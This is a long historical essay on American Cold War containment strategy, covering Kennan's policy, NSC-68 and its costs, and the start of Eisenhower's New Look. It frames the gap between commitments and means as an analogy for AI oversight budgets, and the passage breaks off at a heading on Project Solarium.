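# Raising means or trimming commitments: Cold War containment and the same choice in AI oversight

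## The gap between commitments and means, and Gaddis's two ways of closing it

Containment was the American policy, from 1947 to 1989, of blocking Soviet expansion until the Soviet Union changed its conduct. The United States promised to check Soviet power in more places than it could easily afford to defend, and every administration had to deal with the gap. Any body whose duties exceed its budget faces the same problem, including those responsible for AI oversight, the public or independent supervision of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

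The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union grew out of the end of the Second World War. They had fought Germany as allies, but when the war ended their armies faced each other across Europe, with exhausted countries on both sides of the line. Communist governments took over Eastern Europe under Soviet direction, communist parties had large followings in France and Italy, and communist forces were fighting civil wars in Greece and China. American officials wanted to stop the spread of communism without starting a third world war.

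George Kennan, a diplomat who had served in Moscow, gave the policy its name in a July 1947 article signed "X". He called for a "patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Russian expansion. Wright recounts in *Mr. "X" and Containment* that readers soon identified the author and took the article as a guide to official thinking. President Harry Truman had already made the largest promise of the period. The Truman Doctrine of March 1947 committed the country to aid any nation threatened by domestic or foreign subversion, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan’s “X” Plus Fifty* (1997) summarizes it. In June, Truman's Secretary of State, George Marshall, proposed the Marshall Plan, a program of economic aid for Europe. In July, Congress passed a law that reorganized the armed forces and created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council (NSC), a committee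 of the president's senior advisers on foreign and military affairs.

The Council advises the president, who makes the decisions. The documents in *Forging the Strategy of Containment* show that Truman ordered a review of strategy in January 1950 and that officials wrote NSC-68, the best-known NSC paper, in response. Congress then has to vote the money, and it can refuse, delay or trim the request. So a president can make a commitment in a single speech but depends on others for the means to meet it. Bill Evers, reviewing the historian John Lewis Gaddis in Reason's *Foreign Policy* (1983), writes that fiscal conservatives in Congress, the Council of Economic Advisers and the Budget Bureau held military spending down after 1945. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026) puts the defense budget before the rearmament of 1950 at roughly $13 billion a year.

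### Four ways to close the gap

The gap is the difference between the means a government needs to meet its commitments and the means it has. "Means" here covers money, soldiers, weapons, legal powers and skilled people.

Suppose a government has 20 units of means and ten commitments that need 3 units each. It needs 30 units, so the gap is 10. It can raise its means to 30, or it can keep six commitments, which take 18 units, and give up the other four. It can also keep all ten with its 20 units if it finds a method that does the same job with 2 units each, or if it reaches an agreement with its opponent that reduces the danger to each commitment enough that 2 units suffice with the old method.

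The last two remedies have the same effect on the arithmetic and are easy to confuse. A method that requires fewer resources changes what the government does, while an agreement changes what the opponent does and lasts only as long as the opponent keeps to it. Governments can also combine the remedies. If a government drops two commitments and reduces what each of the remaining eight requires to 2.5 units, the total is again 20.

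All of the numbers are less firm than the example makes them look. The 3 units depend on a judgment about how dangerous the opponent is. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that Soviet leaders mainly wanted security and reconstruction after the war and that American officials misread them. If he is right, part of the gap came from overestimating the threat, and a better reading of Moscow would have closed that part without any extra spending. The 20 units are uncertain too. Senator Robert Taft held that a government can spend only so much in peacetime and "still maintain a free economy", a view that Gaddis cites and Evers repeats. Taft was describing a limit he did not want the country to cross, rather than one it could not cross. Much of the later quarrel over containment was about which kind of limit the budget was.

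### Symmetric and asymmetric containment

In *Strategies of Containment*, first published in 1982 and revised in 2005, Gaddis examines how well each administration's strategy fitted objectives to resources. Dryden's review of the book also highlights this standard. Gaddis found that American policy had swung between two types of strategy, and he restated the difference between them in a later essay for the Hoover Institution.

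The two ways of closing the gap start from different beliefs about means. Those who practiced asymmetric containment (Gaddis writes "asymmetrical") thought American means were limited and hard to expand, so interests had to shrink to fit them, and officials had to separate vital interests from peripheral ones. Those who practiced symmetric containment thought means could grow. NSC-68 rested on the argument that defense spending would stimulate the economy and so help pay for itself. If that is true, there is much less reason to rank interests, and NSC-68 treated no part of the world as peripheral.

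The two types also differ in who holds the initiative. Under asymmetric containment, a government chooses when, where and how to answer a challenge. A Dickinson College course page quotes the book's formula, "applying one's own strengths against adversary weaknesses", as opposed to matching the adversary in everything. Under symmetric containment, the government answers challenges wherever they occur and at the same level. That denies the opponent easy openings, but it lets the opponent decide where the contest takes place and how much it costs. Gaddis thinks this happened in Vietnam, where the United States would neither escalate nor leave.

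Gaddis sees two weaknesses in asymmetric containment. A place that looked peripheral can suddenly become vital, as South Korea did in 1950. And a government that has not prepared to fight there on a modest scale may have to choose between escalating and doing nothing. Symmetric containment was an attempt to correct both weaknesses.

A second pair of terms concerns geography. Strongpoint defense means holding only the few places whose loss would change the balance of power, while perimeter defense means treating every point on the boundary as vital. The teaching notes in Dickinson College's *NSC-68 (1950)* classify NSC-68 as perimeter defense, and the paper's best-known sentence shows why, calling a defeat of free institutions anywhere "a defeat everywhere". The terms can be confusing because the "defensive perimeter" that American planners of the late 1940s described in the Pacific meant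 a line of islands, with no commitments on the Asian mainland. In Gaddis's terms, that was much closer to strongpoint defense.

Gaddis puts three strategies under the asymmetric type and two under the symmetric. Set against the four ways of closing a gap, they line up like this:

| Strategy | Gaddis's type | Main way of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kennan's containment, 1947–1949 | Asymmetric | Fewer commitments, and economic aid in place of armies |
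| NSC-68, from 1950 | Symmetric | More means |
| New Look, under Eisenhower | Asymmetric | Cheaper methods: nuclear threats, alliances, covert action |
| Flexible response, under Kennedy and Johnson | Symmetric | More means |
| Détente, under Nixon and Ford | Asymmetric | Agreements with Moscow, and an opening to China |

Ronald Reagan fits neither type, since he raised means and still chose where to compete. Even the five fit the types only roughly. Gaddis has said he meant the distinction as a generalization about particular administrations, not as a theory of strategy. The US Marine Corps manual *Strategy* treats symmetry as a matter of degree, because most strategies mix the two.

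The right-hand column shows that asymmetric containment, unlike symmetric containment, covers several remedies, which share little beyond the assumption that means will not grow. A government that drops a commitment accepts that it may lose the place, and goes wrong if the place turns out to matter. A government that switches to a cheaper method still promises to hold the place, and goes wrong if the opponent does not believe the threat or finds a way around it. Eisenhower's record with nuclear threats is therefore poor evidence for or against narrowing commitments, although both are called asymmetric containment. Someone who accepts that means are limited still has to choose among these remedies.

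### Kennan's policy, 1947 to 1949

In Gaddis's first case, Kennan used nearly all of the mixture at once. In late April 1947 Marshall came home from talks in Moscow convinced that the Soviets wanted Europe to break down. The next day, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004), he told Kennan to set up a planning unit in the State Department, the Policy Planning Staff. Kennan ran it until 1950.

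Kennan began by shortening the list of places that mattered. Heer's *Kennan in the 21st Century* lists his five centers of industrial power as the United States, the United Kingdom, Western Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. Apart from the United States and the Soviet Union itself, that left three to keep out of Soviet hands. In practice, Kennan also accepted the government's view that the Middle East was vital, and he wanted the Philippines as a bulwark in the Pacific.

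In November 1947 Marshall asked Kennan for a brief survey of the world to present to the Cabinet, and Kennan delivered it a day later. In the Policy Planning Staff's *Résumé of World Situation*, he wrote that four things had halted the Soviet advance. The United States had refused to withdraw its troops from former enemy countries before a peace settlement, had given or offered economic aid, and had worked against Soviet aims through the United Nations. The wave of postwar radicalism had also ebbed by itself. Kennan thought the three American efforts had stretched the country's resources "dangerously far", and that the aid program for Europe would probably be the last effort of its kind that Americans could, or should, make. He proposed strengthening local resistance and getting other countries to take on part of the work.

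Marshall read a version of the paper's summary to the Cabinet on November 7, and Truman afterwards asked for a copy of the full statement. Kennan's first point had been that many people "vastly exaggerated" the danger of war. Marshall moved it to the end and cut "vastly". He kept the warning that the present situation would in the long run impose burdens beyond American resources. The Cabinet therefore heard the argument about limited means nearly intact, but a softer version of the argument that the threat was smaller than it looked.

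In Europe, Kennan's cheaper method was economic aid. He wrote in the Policy Planning Staff's *Review of Current Trends U.S. Foreign Policy* of February 1948 that using American troops against local communists was generally "a risky and profitless undertaking". Money and goods would instead help Western Europeans resist communism themselves. Part of the saving came from passing the cost to others. He wanted West Germany's neighbors to take more responsibility for it and Britain to keep its bases in the Middle East, which American forces could use in a war anyway. Such arrangements reduce the American share of a commitment's cost but not the total, and they last only as long as the ally can pay.

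Kennan did not rule out threatening force. In Greece and Italy, he planned to show Moscow that communist gains would bring American power closer. A communist government in Greece would lead to American air bases in Libya and Crete, and an uprising in northern Italy would bring American forces back to the airfields at Foggia, in the south. Kennan expected Soviet leaders to care more about those bases than about the Greek and Italian communist parties, and so to restrain the parties. This was a very pure form of asymmetric containment, because the United States would respond in a different place and by a different method from the challenge.

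He also wanted an agreement with the Russians. He thought they would be ready to bargain seriously once aid had restored confidence in Western Europe, and that someone who spoke Russian and wanted no credit should then hold secret talks with Stalin. The aim was to reduce communist pressure enough for the United States to withdraw all its forces from the continent and the Mediterranean.

Kennan wanted to cut American commitments in Asia. In the same Policy Planning Staff paper, he wrote that American thinking about the Far East was "greatly over-extended". He expected many Asian peoples to fall under Moscow's influence for a time, and he thought preventing it would take far more of the national effort than Americans would willingly concede. This is almost exactly the gap between commitments and means, with means measured by what the public would willingly give. He proposed to "liquidate as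 rapidly as possible our unsound commitments in China" and to put Japan first. He had already advised getting out of Korea without too much loss of prestige. He wanted a moral retreat as well as a military one. Noting that the United States had about half the world's wealth and 6.3% of its people, he wanted it to keep that advantage and stop talking about human rights and democratization in the Far East.

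Restraint over China also rested on a judgment about the threat. Heer writes that Kennan did not believe Moscow would ever control a communist China, so he never thought containment applied there. It did apply to Japan, where in 1947 and 1948 he led the shift in occupation policy from punishment to economic recovery, the Asian counterpart of the Marshall Plan.

Washington continued to give China limited help instead of dropping it outright. The Foreign Service Journal credits Kennan and his colleague John Paton Davies with a leading part in this policy, which avoided deep involvement and led to the China Aid Act of 1948. The Act included a grant of $125 million, which the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948, The Far East* (1973) lists under military assistance, next to Chinese pleas for more. A government that is leaving a commitment often keeps paying something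 toward it, so it saves less than the commitment's full cost.

Gaddis says that the Truman administration largely followed Kennan's advice between 1947 and 1949. The aid to Europe, the recovery of Japan and the restraint in China support this view. But the Truman Doctrine's open-ended promise remained in place, and in 1949 the United States joined NATO, a standing military alliance whose creation Kennan had resisted. Kennan also did not control the aid to Europe. Congress debated the program so slowly that he feared a result that was "too little, too late, or both", and he expected a separate agency to run it, with the State Department reduced to giving advice.

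Evers goes further and doubts that Kennan believed in his own limits. He says Kennan called for American military intervention in Greece, Italy and Taiwan, and later stretched containment to cover Korea without much difficulty. The February 1948 paper offers mixed evidence on the first claim, since Kennan generally argued against using troops but recommended threatening new bases. Evers is plainly right about Korea. In 1947 Kennan had written that Korea was "not of decisive strategic importance", but when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, he was unwilling to let it fall. Gewen, in *The Two Faces of American Diplomacy*, quotes him as reasoning that a Soviet success there would do damage in nearly every other theater of the conflict.

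That reason is a problem for strongpoint defense in general, because it means that a government cannot drop one commitment without affecting the others. In the example of the ten commitments, the government gives up four and keeps six, which takes 18 of its 20 units. If one of the four then falls, allies lose confidence, the opponent grows bolder, and each of the remaining six needs 4 units instead of 3. The government now needs 24 units, so it is short again and has fewer commitments left to give up.

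## How NSC-68 raised the means, and what rearmament left uncovered

If giving up one commitment makes the others harder to keep, a government has good reason to keep them all and raise its means. Paul Nitze made that case inside the Truman administration. He took over the Policy Planning Staff from Kennan in January 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb and the communists had won the civil war in mainland China. From February to April he led the State and Defense Department officials who wrote NSC-68. In *NSC-68*, Drew (1994) collects the paper, the cost studies that followed it and a 1993 lecture in which Nitze looked back on the work.

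### The threat

NSC-68 argued that Soviet leaders wanted to keep absolute power at home and in the countries they already controlled, and that to do this they had to extend their authority until nobody could effectively oppose it. For several centuries, other states had been able to combine against a power with such ambitions, but two world wars had ruined or badly weakened most of them. NSC-68 warned that if the Soviet Union now took over another large area, there might be no coalition strong enough to face it.

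The drafters then dated the danger to 1954. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The drafters assumed that roughly half would reach their targets, so 200 bombs meant about 100 hits on the United States, enough to damage the country seriously. Nitze said in his lecture that 1954 was a year of increased danger, when a United States that had done nothing in the meantime would no longer dare to use nuclear weapons first. Before 1954, American bombs could make up for weak conventional (non-nuclear) forces. He denied that the date was a forecast of war, though many readers later took it for one.

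On paper, the Soviet Union had 175 divisions, 55 of them armored or mechanized. Nitze's group used this figure, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rearmament Versus Retrenchment*, an official history. The intelligence agencies later found that only a third of the divisions were at full strength. Another third were at half strength, and the rest had little more than a skeleton staff. That works out to about 58 divisions ready to fight and perhaps 90 divisions' worth of soldiers in all, or half the number on paper.

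The correction shrinks the Soviet lead without removing it, since the US Army planned to have ten divisions in the coming year. Ojserkis similarly argues in his doctoral thesis on the build-up, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, that Soviet conventional superiority in Europe was real, though the Truman administration perhaps overstated it. He disagrees with historians who doubt that it existed. So the drafters were probably right that the West was weaker on the ground, but they were wrong about how much it would take to catch up. That error was expensive because their plan sized American forces by the threat.

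The dispute over Soviet intentions was harder to settle. Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist in the State Department, held that Soviet leaders cared most about their power at home, next about their control of the satellite states, and only third about spreading communism further. He and Kennan thought the early drafts overstated the importance of the third aim. Nitze rewrote the passage to follow Bohlen's order, and the final text puts power at home first and the satellites second. But the next sentence largely undoes this change by making both aims depend on "the dynamic extension of their authority". Bohlen's view implied that a Soviet leader might give up a gain abroad to protect his position at home, while the final text implied that he could not feel safe at home without such gains. Nitze admitted that he never satisfied either man.

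Nitze answered them first by saying that NSC-68 reaffirmed the existing policy paper, NSC 20/4 of 1948, which Kennan had masterminded. This is only half right. NSC 20/4 names world domination as the ultimate Soviet aim, but it adds that Soviet policies at the time were "probably motivated in large measure by defensive considerations". Nitze also answered that the conflict went deeper than particular interests. As he saw it, Soviet leaders could not compromise because they believed that communism would triumph everywhere and that they had a duty to help it do so. He conceded that others thought this judgment wrong, and he left the question to historians.

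Much of the cost of containment depended on whether Soviet leaders could compromise. If they could not, no agreement with them would reduce the danger to any commitment, and the United States would have to close the gap between its means and its commitments some other way. If Bohlen was right, Soviet leaders had things of their own to protect and so reasons to bargain.

### Four courses of action

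NSC-68 described containment as a policy of gradual coercion and said that without superior strength it was "no more than a policy of bluff". In its view, the United States was already close to bluffing. The country had no forces ready to defeat a limited Soviet move on the spot, so it would have to respond with all-out war or let the move pass.

NSC-68 acknowledged a "sharp disparity between our actual military strength and our commitments". But it said the country's strength should be related to "the world situation confronting us", not to its commitments alone. By that measure, a government cannot close the gap just by trimming its commitments, because the world situation depends largely on what its opponent is able to do.

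The new measure also explains why the drafters recognized no peripheral regions. Their example was Czechoslovakia, where communists had seized power in 1948. The country's factories had already been at Soviet disposal, so the West lost little in material terms, but the drafters held that it suffered a worse loss on "the intangible scale of values". Kennan had ranked places by their industry. If the measure is instead the damage to free institutions and to other people's confidence in them, a poor country can matter as much as a rich one, and there is no obvious line between vital and peripheral regions.

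The drafters then compared four courses of action. The first was to continue current policies and programs. If the United States did so, they expected its strength to keep declining relative to Soviet strength, and its allies to lose heart and drift toward neutrality. The United States would withdraw step by step under pressure until it found that it had given up positions of vital interest.

The second course was isolation, a deliberate retreat to the Western Hemisphere. NSC-68 acknowledged that this seemed to bring commitments and capabilities "into harmony by reducing the former", but objected that capabilities are relative. Once the Americans had gone, the Soviet Union would probably dominate most of Europe and Asia and acquire a potential far greater than America's. Dropping a commitment can therefore increase the opponent's means as well as save one's own. Kennan had worried that a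 loss in Korea would do damage elsewhere, mostly by emboldening the other side, whereas NSC-68 described a more direct loss of factories, people and raw materials.

The third course was a preventive war. The drafters thought an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army would then overrun Europe. They also expected that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That left the fourth course, a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength in the non-communist world. The drafters did not count negotiation as a separate course. They thought a settlement at that moment would reflect American weakness, so they wanted the build-up first. They saw talks mainly as a way to win public support for the build-up and, later, to record Soviet retreats.

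The comparison is lopsided because the drafters examined only the option of giving up commitments entirely. They could have considered defending Western Europe and Japan properly while leaving much of the Asian mainland to itself, roughly as Kennan had recommended. Their argument about resources is a strong reason not to abandon the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, but a weak reason not to abandon Korea, which had little industry to hand over. To rule out a partial withdrawal, they had to rely on the argument from Czechoslovakia, which rested on confidence and values, and these are much harder to measure than steel production.

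### The economic case

NSC-68 said that budgetary considerations would have to give way to the "stark fact" that American independence might be at stake. It also argued that the country could afford the build-up and, in the long run, might hardly notice the cost.

NSC-68 first compared the shares of national product that the two countries spent on their militaries, which were 6 to 7 percent for the United States and 13.8 percent for the Soviet Union. But the American economy was nearly four times as large, with a product of about $250 billion in 1949 against $65 billion. These figures imply that the United States spent about $16 billion on its military and the Soviet Union about $9 billion. NSC-68 explained that a dollar bought the Soviet Union considerably more fighting power because its soldiers and civilians lived so poorly, and added that the Soviet Union put nearly twice as much steel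 to military use as the United States did. The percentages are a poor guide to which country was stronger, but they do show that the United States had more room to increase its effort.

By that test the United States had an overwhelming advantage. The Soviet Union was putting about 40 percent of its resources into the military and investment and could reach perhaps 50 percent in an emergency. The United States was putting in about 22 percent, counting foreign aid, and had gone above 50 percent in the Second World War. The drafters wrote that American means were limited mainly by the decision about how to allocate resources, and less by the ability to produce them.

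NSC-68 also argued that the whole economy could grow. Output was running at about $256 billion a year in late 1949, slightly below its 1948 peak. In his economic report of January 1950, Truman had said it could soon reach $300 billion. Part of the yearly growth could then pay for the build-up, so nobody's standard of living would have to fall.

NSC-68 contains no estimate of its own cost, but Nitze privately expected the military budget to roughly triple, from about $13 billion to about $40 billion a year. Growth in national output from $256 billion to $300 billion would add $44 billion. The increase in defense would take $27 billion of that, leaving $17 billion more for everything else. On these figures, the country could triple its defense budget and still live a little better.

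The sum is correct, but it assumes that the economy had idle capacity and that defense spending would put it to use. There was some idle capacity. About 4.75 million Americans were unemployed in March 1950, compared with about 1 million in 1943, and industrial production had fallen by 10 percent since early 1948. But if the economy was going to recover anyway, the $44 billion would have come without rearmament, and the public would have had all of it instead of $17 billion. Defense spending is free only to the extent that it causes the growth, and the drafters claimed just that it "might" help.

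The calculation also assumes steady prices. If prices rose by 10 percent, an output of $300 billion would be worth only about $273 billion at the old prices. Real growth would then be $17 billion, less than the increase in defense. Growth also goes first to workers and companies, so to fund the increase the government would have to tax away about 61 cents of every new dollar, or borrow. Heavy borrowing in an economy already near full capacity pushes prices up, so the assumption of steady prices would fail too. NSC-68's program did include higher taxes and, if necessary, cuts in other federal spending.

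NSC-68's best evidence came from the Second World War. Between 1939 and 1944, personal consumption rose by about a fifth after adjusting for inflation, even though the government was taking $60 billion to $65 billion more of the country's output. This shows that military spending and consumption can grow together, but they might not have done so in 1950, because in 1939 the country was still coming out of the Depression and had far more idle workers and factories to draw on.

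Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of Truman's Council of Economic Advisers, was the economist most closely associated with the case. He agreed with Nitze that the country could sustain a $40 billion defense budget if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. He would rather have spent the money on civilian programs, so he had no particular reason to overstate how much defense spending the economy could support. In May 1950 the Council advised that the country could undertake "substantial new programs" without serious danger to living standards, but it warned that the public widely believed the opposite and that this belief would limit what anyone could realistically propose. The Council and Kennan had both found that the public's willingness limited American means. Kennan treated that limit as more or less fixed, while the Council thought education and persuasion could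 move it somewhat.

Nitze complained in 1993 that the administration had relied heavily on deficits to pay for the build-up. He had opposed this, and he blamed it for the persistent inflation that followed. He was right that Keyserling had attached a condition about taxes to his approval. But he probably remembered more borrowing than there was, since Congress raised taxes sharply in 1950 and 1951 and the federal budget was in surplus in fiscal 1951.

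### From no price to $48.2 billion

NSC-68 contains no cost figures because Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, told its drafters to leave them out. According to Nitze, Acheson thought the government should first decide which policy was right and deal separately with how to carry it out, because the state of the domestic economy should not affect the choice.

The drafters also had a tactical reason to leave out a cost figure. Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had promised Truman a military budget of about $13 billion and suspected the State Department of plotting to exceed it. In March he broke up a briefing on the draft after fourteen minutes. Senior officers were so used to the ceiling that, in Nitze's words, an increase of more than $5 billion was "beyond their imaginations", while the drafters were informally discussing $35 billion to $50 billion a year. Johnson eventually signed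 the paper, but *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes Nitze as admitting in 1953 that with such a figure in it "we never would have gotten the concurrences".

Acheson's rule makes some sense if means can always grow to fit the policy, as the drafters believed. But NSC-68 rejected current programs as inadequate without working out what an adequate program would contain, so readers could not tell whether the fourth course would close the gap or only narrow it. Truman saw the problem. "I will not," he said, "buy a pig in a poke." On April 12 he sent the paper to the National Security Council and asked for a list of programs and their probable cost.

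Budget figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. A request is what the president asks Congress for. Obligational authority is permission to sign contracts and hire people. Outlays are the money the Treasury pays out, sometimes years after the contract in the case of a ship or an aircraft. In January 1950, for example, Truman told Congress that defense programs needed $13.1 billion of obligational authority for fiscal 1951, which ran from July 1950 to June 1951. Of this, $12.8 billion was new and the rest was carried over from earlier years. He forecast outlays of $13.5 billion.

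North Korea invaded South Korea in June, while officials were still working out the cost. That summer Truman asked Congress for another $10 billion for the armed forces and $4 billion for military aid, most of it for Europe. Johnson, who had defended the ceiling, approved an increase in the army from 630,000 to 834,000. In September the Council's committee delivered NSC-68/1, which put the cost of all security programs at $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. Besides the armed forces, this covered foreign aid, civil defense, stocks of raw materials, propaganda and internal security. On September 30 Truman approved the conclusions of NSC-68 but put off deciding on NSC-68/1 and its figures.

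China's massive attack in Korea in November ended the delay. Truman asked for a further $16.8 billion for defense, and the military chiefs moved the deadline for the forces planned for 1954 up to June 1952. On December 14, Truman approved the revised program as NSC-68/4. The cost table prepared for that day's meeting has a blank row for the US armed forces, by far the largest item, with a note that the Defense Department would supply the numbers. The department had still not supplied them when Truman gave his approval, although eight months earlier he had refused to approve the program without knowing its cost.

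| Date | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| January 1950 | $13.1 billion | Obligational authority needed for defense, fiscal 1951 |
| January 1950 | $13.5 billion | Forecast of defense outlays, fiscal 1951 |
| Early 1950 | $35–50 billion a year | The drafters' informal estimate for the military budget |
| September 1950 | $35.3 billion | NSC-68/1 estimate for all security programs, fiscal 1951 |
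| September 1950 | $63.4 billion | NSC-68/1 estimate for all security programs, 1953 |
| December 1950 | $70 billion a year | Keyserling's forecast of peak outlays on all security programs, first half of 1952 |
| By the end of the process | $48.2 billion | Defense budget Truman endorsed for fiscal 1951 |

The $48.2 billion figure, which Drew takes from Gaddis, is more than three and a half times what Truman had thought enough in January. Some accounts give a higher figure. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68* quotes the historian Ernest May, who wrote that the 1951 budget earmarked $60 billion for defense, more than 18 percent of national product, compared with 5 percent the year before. The difference may be that May counted the whole security program. The December cost table has about $11 billion for foreign aid, stockpiling and the other civilian programs in fiscal 1951,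 which added to $48.2 billion gives about $59 billion.

Spending rose more slowly than the authorized budget. National defense outlays went from about $14 billion in fiscal 1950 to about $24 billion in 1951, $46 billion in 1952 and $53 billion in 1953. In the first year of the buildup, the Treasury paid out only about half the authorized amount. The armed forces grew from about 1.5 million people in mid-1950 to about 3.6 million in mid-1952, and were still close to that size a year later.

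### What consumers would give up

Keyserling's December 1950 memorandum on the new program is a useful check on that spring's optimism. He did not have the Defense Department's figures, so he worked from the planned forces, which included 3.2 million people in uniform by June 1952. He expected security spending to peak in the first half of 1952 at about $70 billion a year, or a quarter of national output.

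To free enough metal, manufacturers would have to cut production of cars and other metal consumer goods by 60 percent or more from the 1950 level. House building would have to fall by more than a third. Civilian radios and television sets might have to disappear because the military needed the electronics. Keyserling also thought price and wage controls were unavoidable, and he warned that under existing and pending tax laws the deficit could exceed $30 billion a year.

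He expected total consumption to fall much less than these cuts suggest, staying within 10 percent of the 1950 level. That would be nearly a quarter above 1944 and more than half again as high as in 1939. He wrote that Americans would be living in luxury by the standards of any other country. The armed forces would take about 4.5 percent of the labor force, compared with more than 17 percent at the wartime peak, and the military would use at most a fifth of the steel. He placed the program about halfway between "business as usual" and a really large-scale effort, and he expected living standards to recover within a few years.

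These numbers do not fit the earlier sum. If $70 billion is a quarter of output, output would be about $280 billion, or $24 billion more than in late 1949. Security spending, including foreign aid, would have risen by about $52 billion, from roughly $18 billion. The difference of $28 billion had to come out of consumption, housing and other uses. The program was larger than $40 billion and the military wanted its forces two years early, so the economy could not grow fast enough to make rearmament painless, as promised. Keyserling's broader claim still holds, since a 10 percent cut in consumption from a record level is far from the collapse that the budget-cutters feared. The United States could raise its means a great deal if people accepted a sacrifice that most would notice but could bear.

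### What the larger forces could not cover

In April, NSC-68 had called for enough military power to defeat, if necessary, Soviet or Soviet-directed aggression "of a limited or total character". In September, the officials who estimated the program's cost had to decide what this meant. Paragraph 5c of NSC-68/1 considers the most literal reading, that American forces must be able to defeat an attack in any theater the Soviet Union chooses, without going to war against Russia itself. If that was the policy, they wrote, the programs and their cost estimates "cannot be responsive to the policies set forth in NSC 68".

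The Defense Department had therefore planned for something smaller. At the start of a war, it aimed to protect the Western Hemisphere, the most important allied regions (Europe above all), and the bases and supply lines they depended on. It also planned to aid allies, attack the Soviet Union by air and sea, and keep a minimum base from which to mobilize for a full war. Some forces could go to a local conflict elsewhere, at some added risk if a world war then broke out. Their success would depend on how much each side sent. The officials doubted that the United States should try to counter a large attack on the Soviet periphery, because the fighting would use up American strength "without ever involving the USSR directly".

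So the planners were ranking regions again, five months after the drafters had refused to. US policy was a perimeter defense, but the force plans looked much more like a strongpoint defense with a reserve. The acceleration in December only brought forward the date for the same forces, and NSC-68/4, which Truman approved, repeats that they would not be adequate to defeat aggression in "Soviet-selected areas around the periphery". The planners hoped the forces would deter such attacks anyway, but by the standard the drafters had set in April, relying on that hope was partly a bluff.

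A budget more than three times as large still left this gap, partly because the opponent chose where to attack. Suppose the opponent of the government with ten commitments can send 8 units against any one of them. The government needs 80 units to match that everywhere, so tripling its means from 20 to 60 still leaves it short. It can manage with fewer if it keeps a reserve to send wherever the attack comes, but a reserve that is fighting in one place cannot go to another. The United States was in this position in the autumn of 1950. NSC-68/1 said that Korea had left "no adequate margin of strength" and that the United States could not respond effectively to a second local attack.

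American officials also raised their estimate of all the forces under Soviet direction, because the North Koreans fought better than expected. The Soviet Union could respond to American rearmament too, and Ojserkis dates a Soviet arms build-up to the same two years as the American one. A government that matches its means to the threat has to add to them each time the threat grows, including when it grows in response to the government's own build-up.

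Commitments grew along with the means, as new forces made new guarantees possible and each guarantee added a place to defend. Before Korea, by Bohlen's later account, the United States had only one political or military commitment outside the Western Hemisphere, the North Atlantic Treaty. By 1955 it had about 450 bases in 36 countries and pacts with some twenty countries outside Latin America, which he attributed to an "overinterpretation of Communism's goal". He counted only formal obligations, not looser promises such as the Truman Doctrine, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

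Timing was also a problem. NSC-68 estimated that a material increase in military power would take two to three years in peacetime. NSC-68/1 acknowledges that the risk of world war might rise during those first years, before the new forces were ready. A government that raises its means still has a gap between means and commitments until the new forces are ready, and its opponent can see them coming.

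The Bureau of the Budget had seen some of this in May 1950, before the war. Its officials were hardly neutral, because they had persuaded Truman to set the $13 billion ceiling, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff history notes that no other agency accused the drafters of overstating the military side of the conflict. The Bureau agreed that there was a case for more military strength. But it argued that the main Russian weapon outside Eastern Europe was revolt against poverty and injustice, and it asked whether people in many countries could see any way to thorough land reform except a communist revolution. More divisions would not help with that. The Bureau also predicted that a policy of relying mainly on military force "can only grow in its demands over time".

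This criticism goes further than paragraph 5c, where the planners conceded that they did not have enough forces for every theater. The Bureau argued that in some theaters forces were the wrong means. The drafters had a partial reply, because they too wanted economic aid to help moderate governments strengthen their institutions and keep popular support. But they asked for only "some increase" in economic aid and a "substantial increase" in military spending, and funding rose accordingly.

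Nitze drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortfall. When Truman's term ended in January 1953, he still thought that American programs had never matched their stated objectives, and that weak conventional forces would bring any crisis closer to nuclear war. In April he told John Foster Dulles, the new Secretary of State, that Americans could easily afford to pay more. But Eisenhower had taken office committed to lower taxes and a balanced budget.

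## How the New Look replaced soldiers with nuclear threats

Eisenhower accepted that the Soviet threat was serious, but he thought the United States could also ruin itself by preparing for it. The problem of defense, he said, was how far a country could go "without destroying from within what you are trying to defend from without". *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), which quotes the remark, describes how his administration turned this worry into the New Look defense policy. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Western Europe during the Second World War, so he could question military budgets with more authority than most presidents.

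From the start, Eisenhower wanted to settle policy and cost together, whereas Acheson had wanted NSC-68's drafters to choose the right policy first and deal with the money later. The National Security Council spent February and early March of 1953 reviewing security policies against their costs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In April Eisenhower told newspaper editors that one heavy bomber cost as much as modern brick schools in more than thirty cities.

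### The damage from overspending

NSC 162/2, the policy paper that the National Security Council (1953) adopted at the end of October, sets out the fiscal case. Tax rates were already close to their wartime peak, yet the government had run a deficit of $9.4 billion in fiscal 1953 and expected another of $3.8 billion in fiscal 1954. Under existing law, tax cuts worth $5 billion a year would take effect in January 1954, and cuts worth another $3 billion would follow in April unless Congress stopped them. Even if Congress did, the council expected large deficits in 1955 and 1956 if spending stayed the same.

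The council feared that borrowing on this scale would cause inflation and that higher taxes would weaken the incentive to work and invest. But it conceded that there was "no precise level or duration" of spending at which serious damage would begin. It knew only that the danger grew with spending and judged it already substantial, which is a weak basis for a spending ceiling. The 1953 deficit was about 2.5 percent of national output, which a growing economy can usually sustain for a few years.

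According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for October 7, Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said that the government could "mulct the country for five years but not for twenty". A deficit of $9.4 billion, repeated for twenty years, would add $188 billion to a federal debt of about $266 billion. Truman's planners had prepared for a year of greatest danger, which they first set at 1954 and then moved up to 1952. When the council adopted NSC 162/2, it noted that the new policy set no date for being ready for war. Eisenhower expected the rivalry to last indefinitely, so he asked what the country could afford to spend every year.

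### Project Solarium

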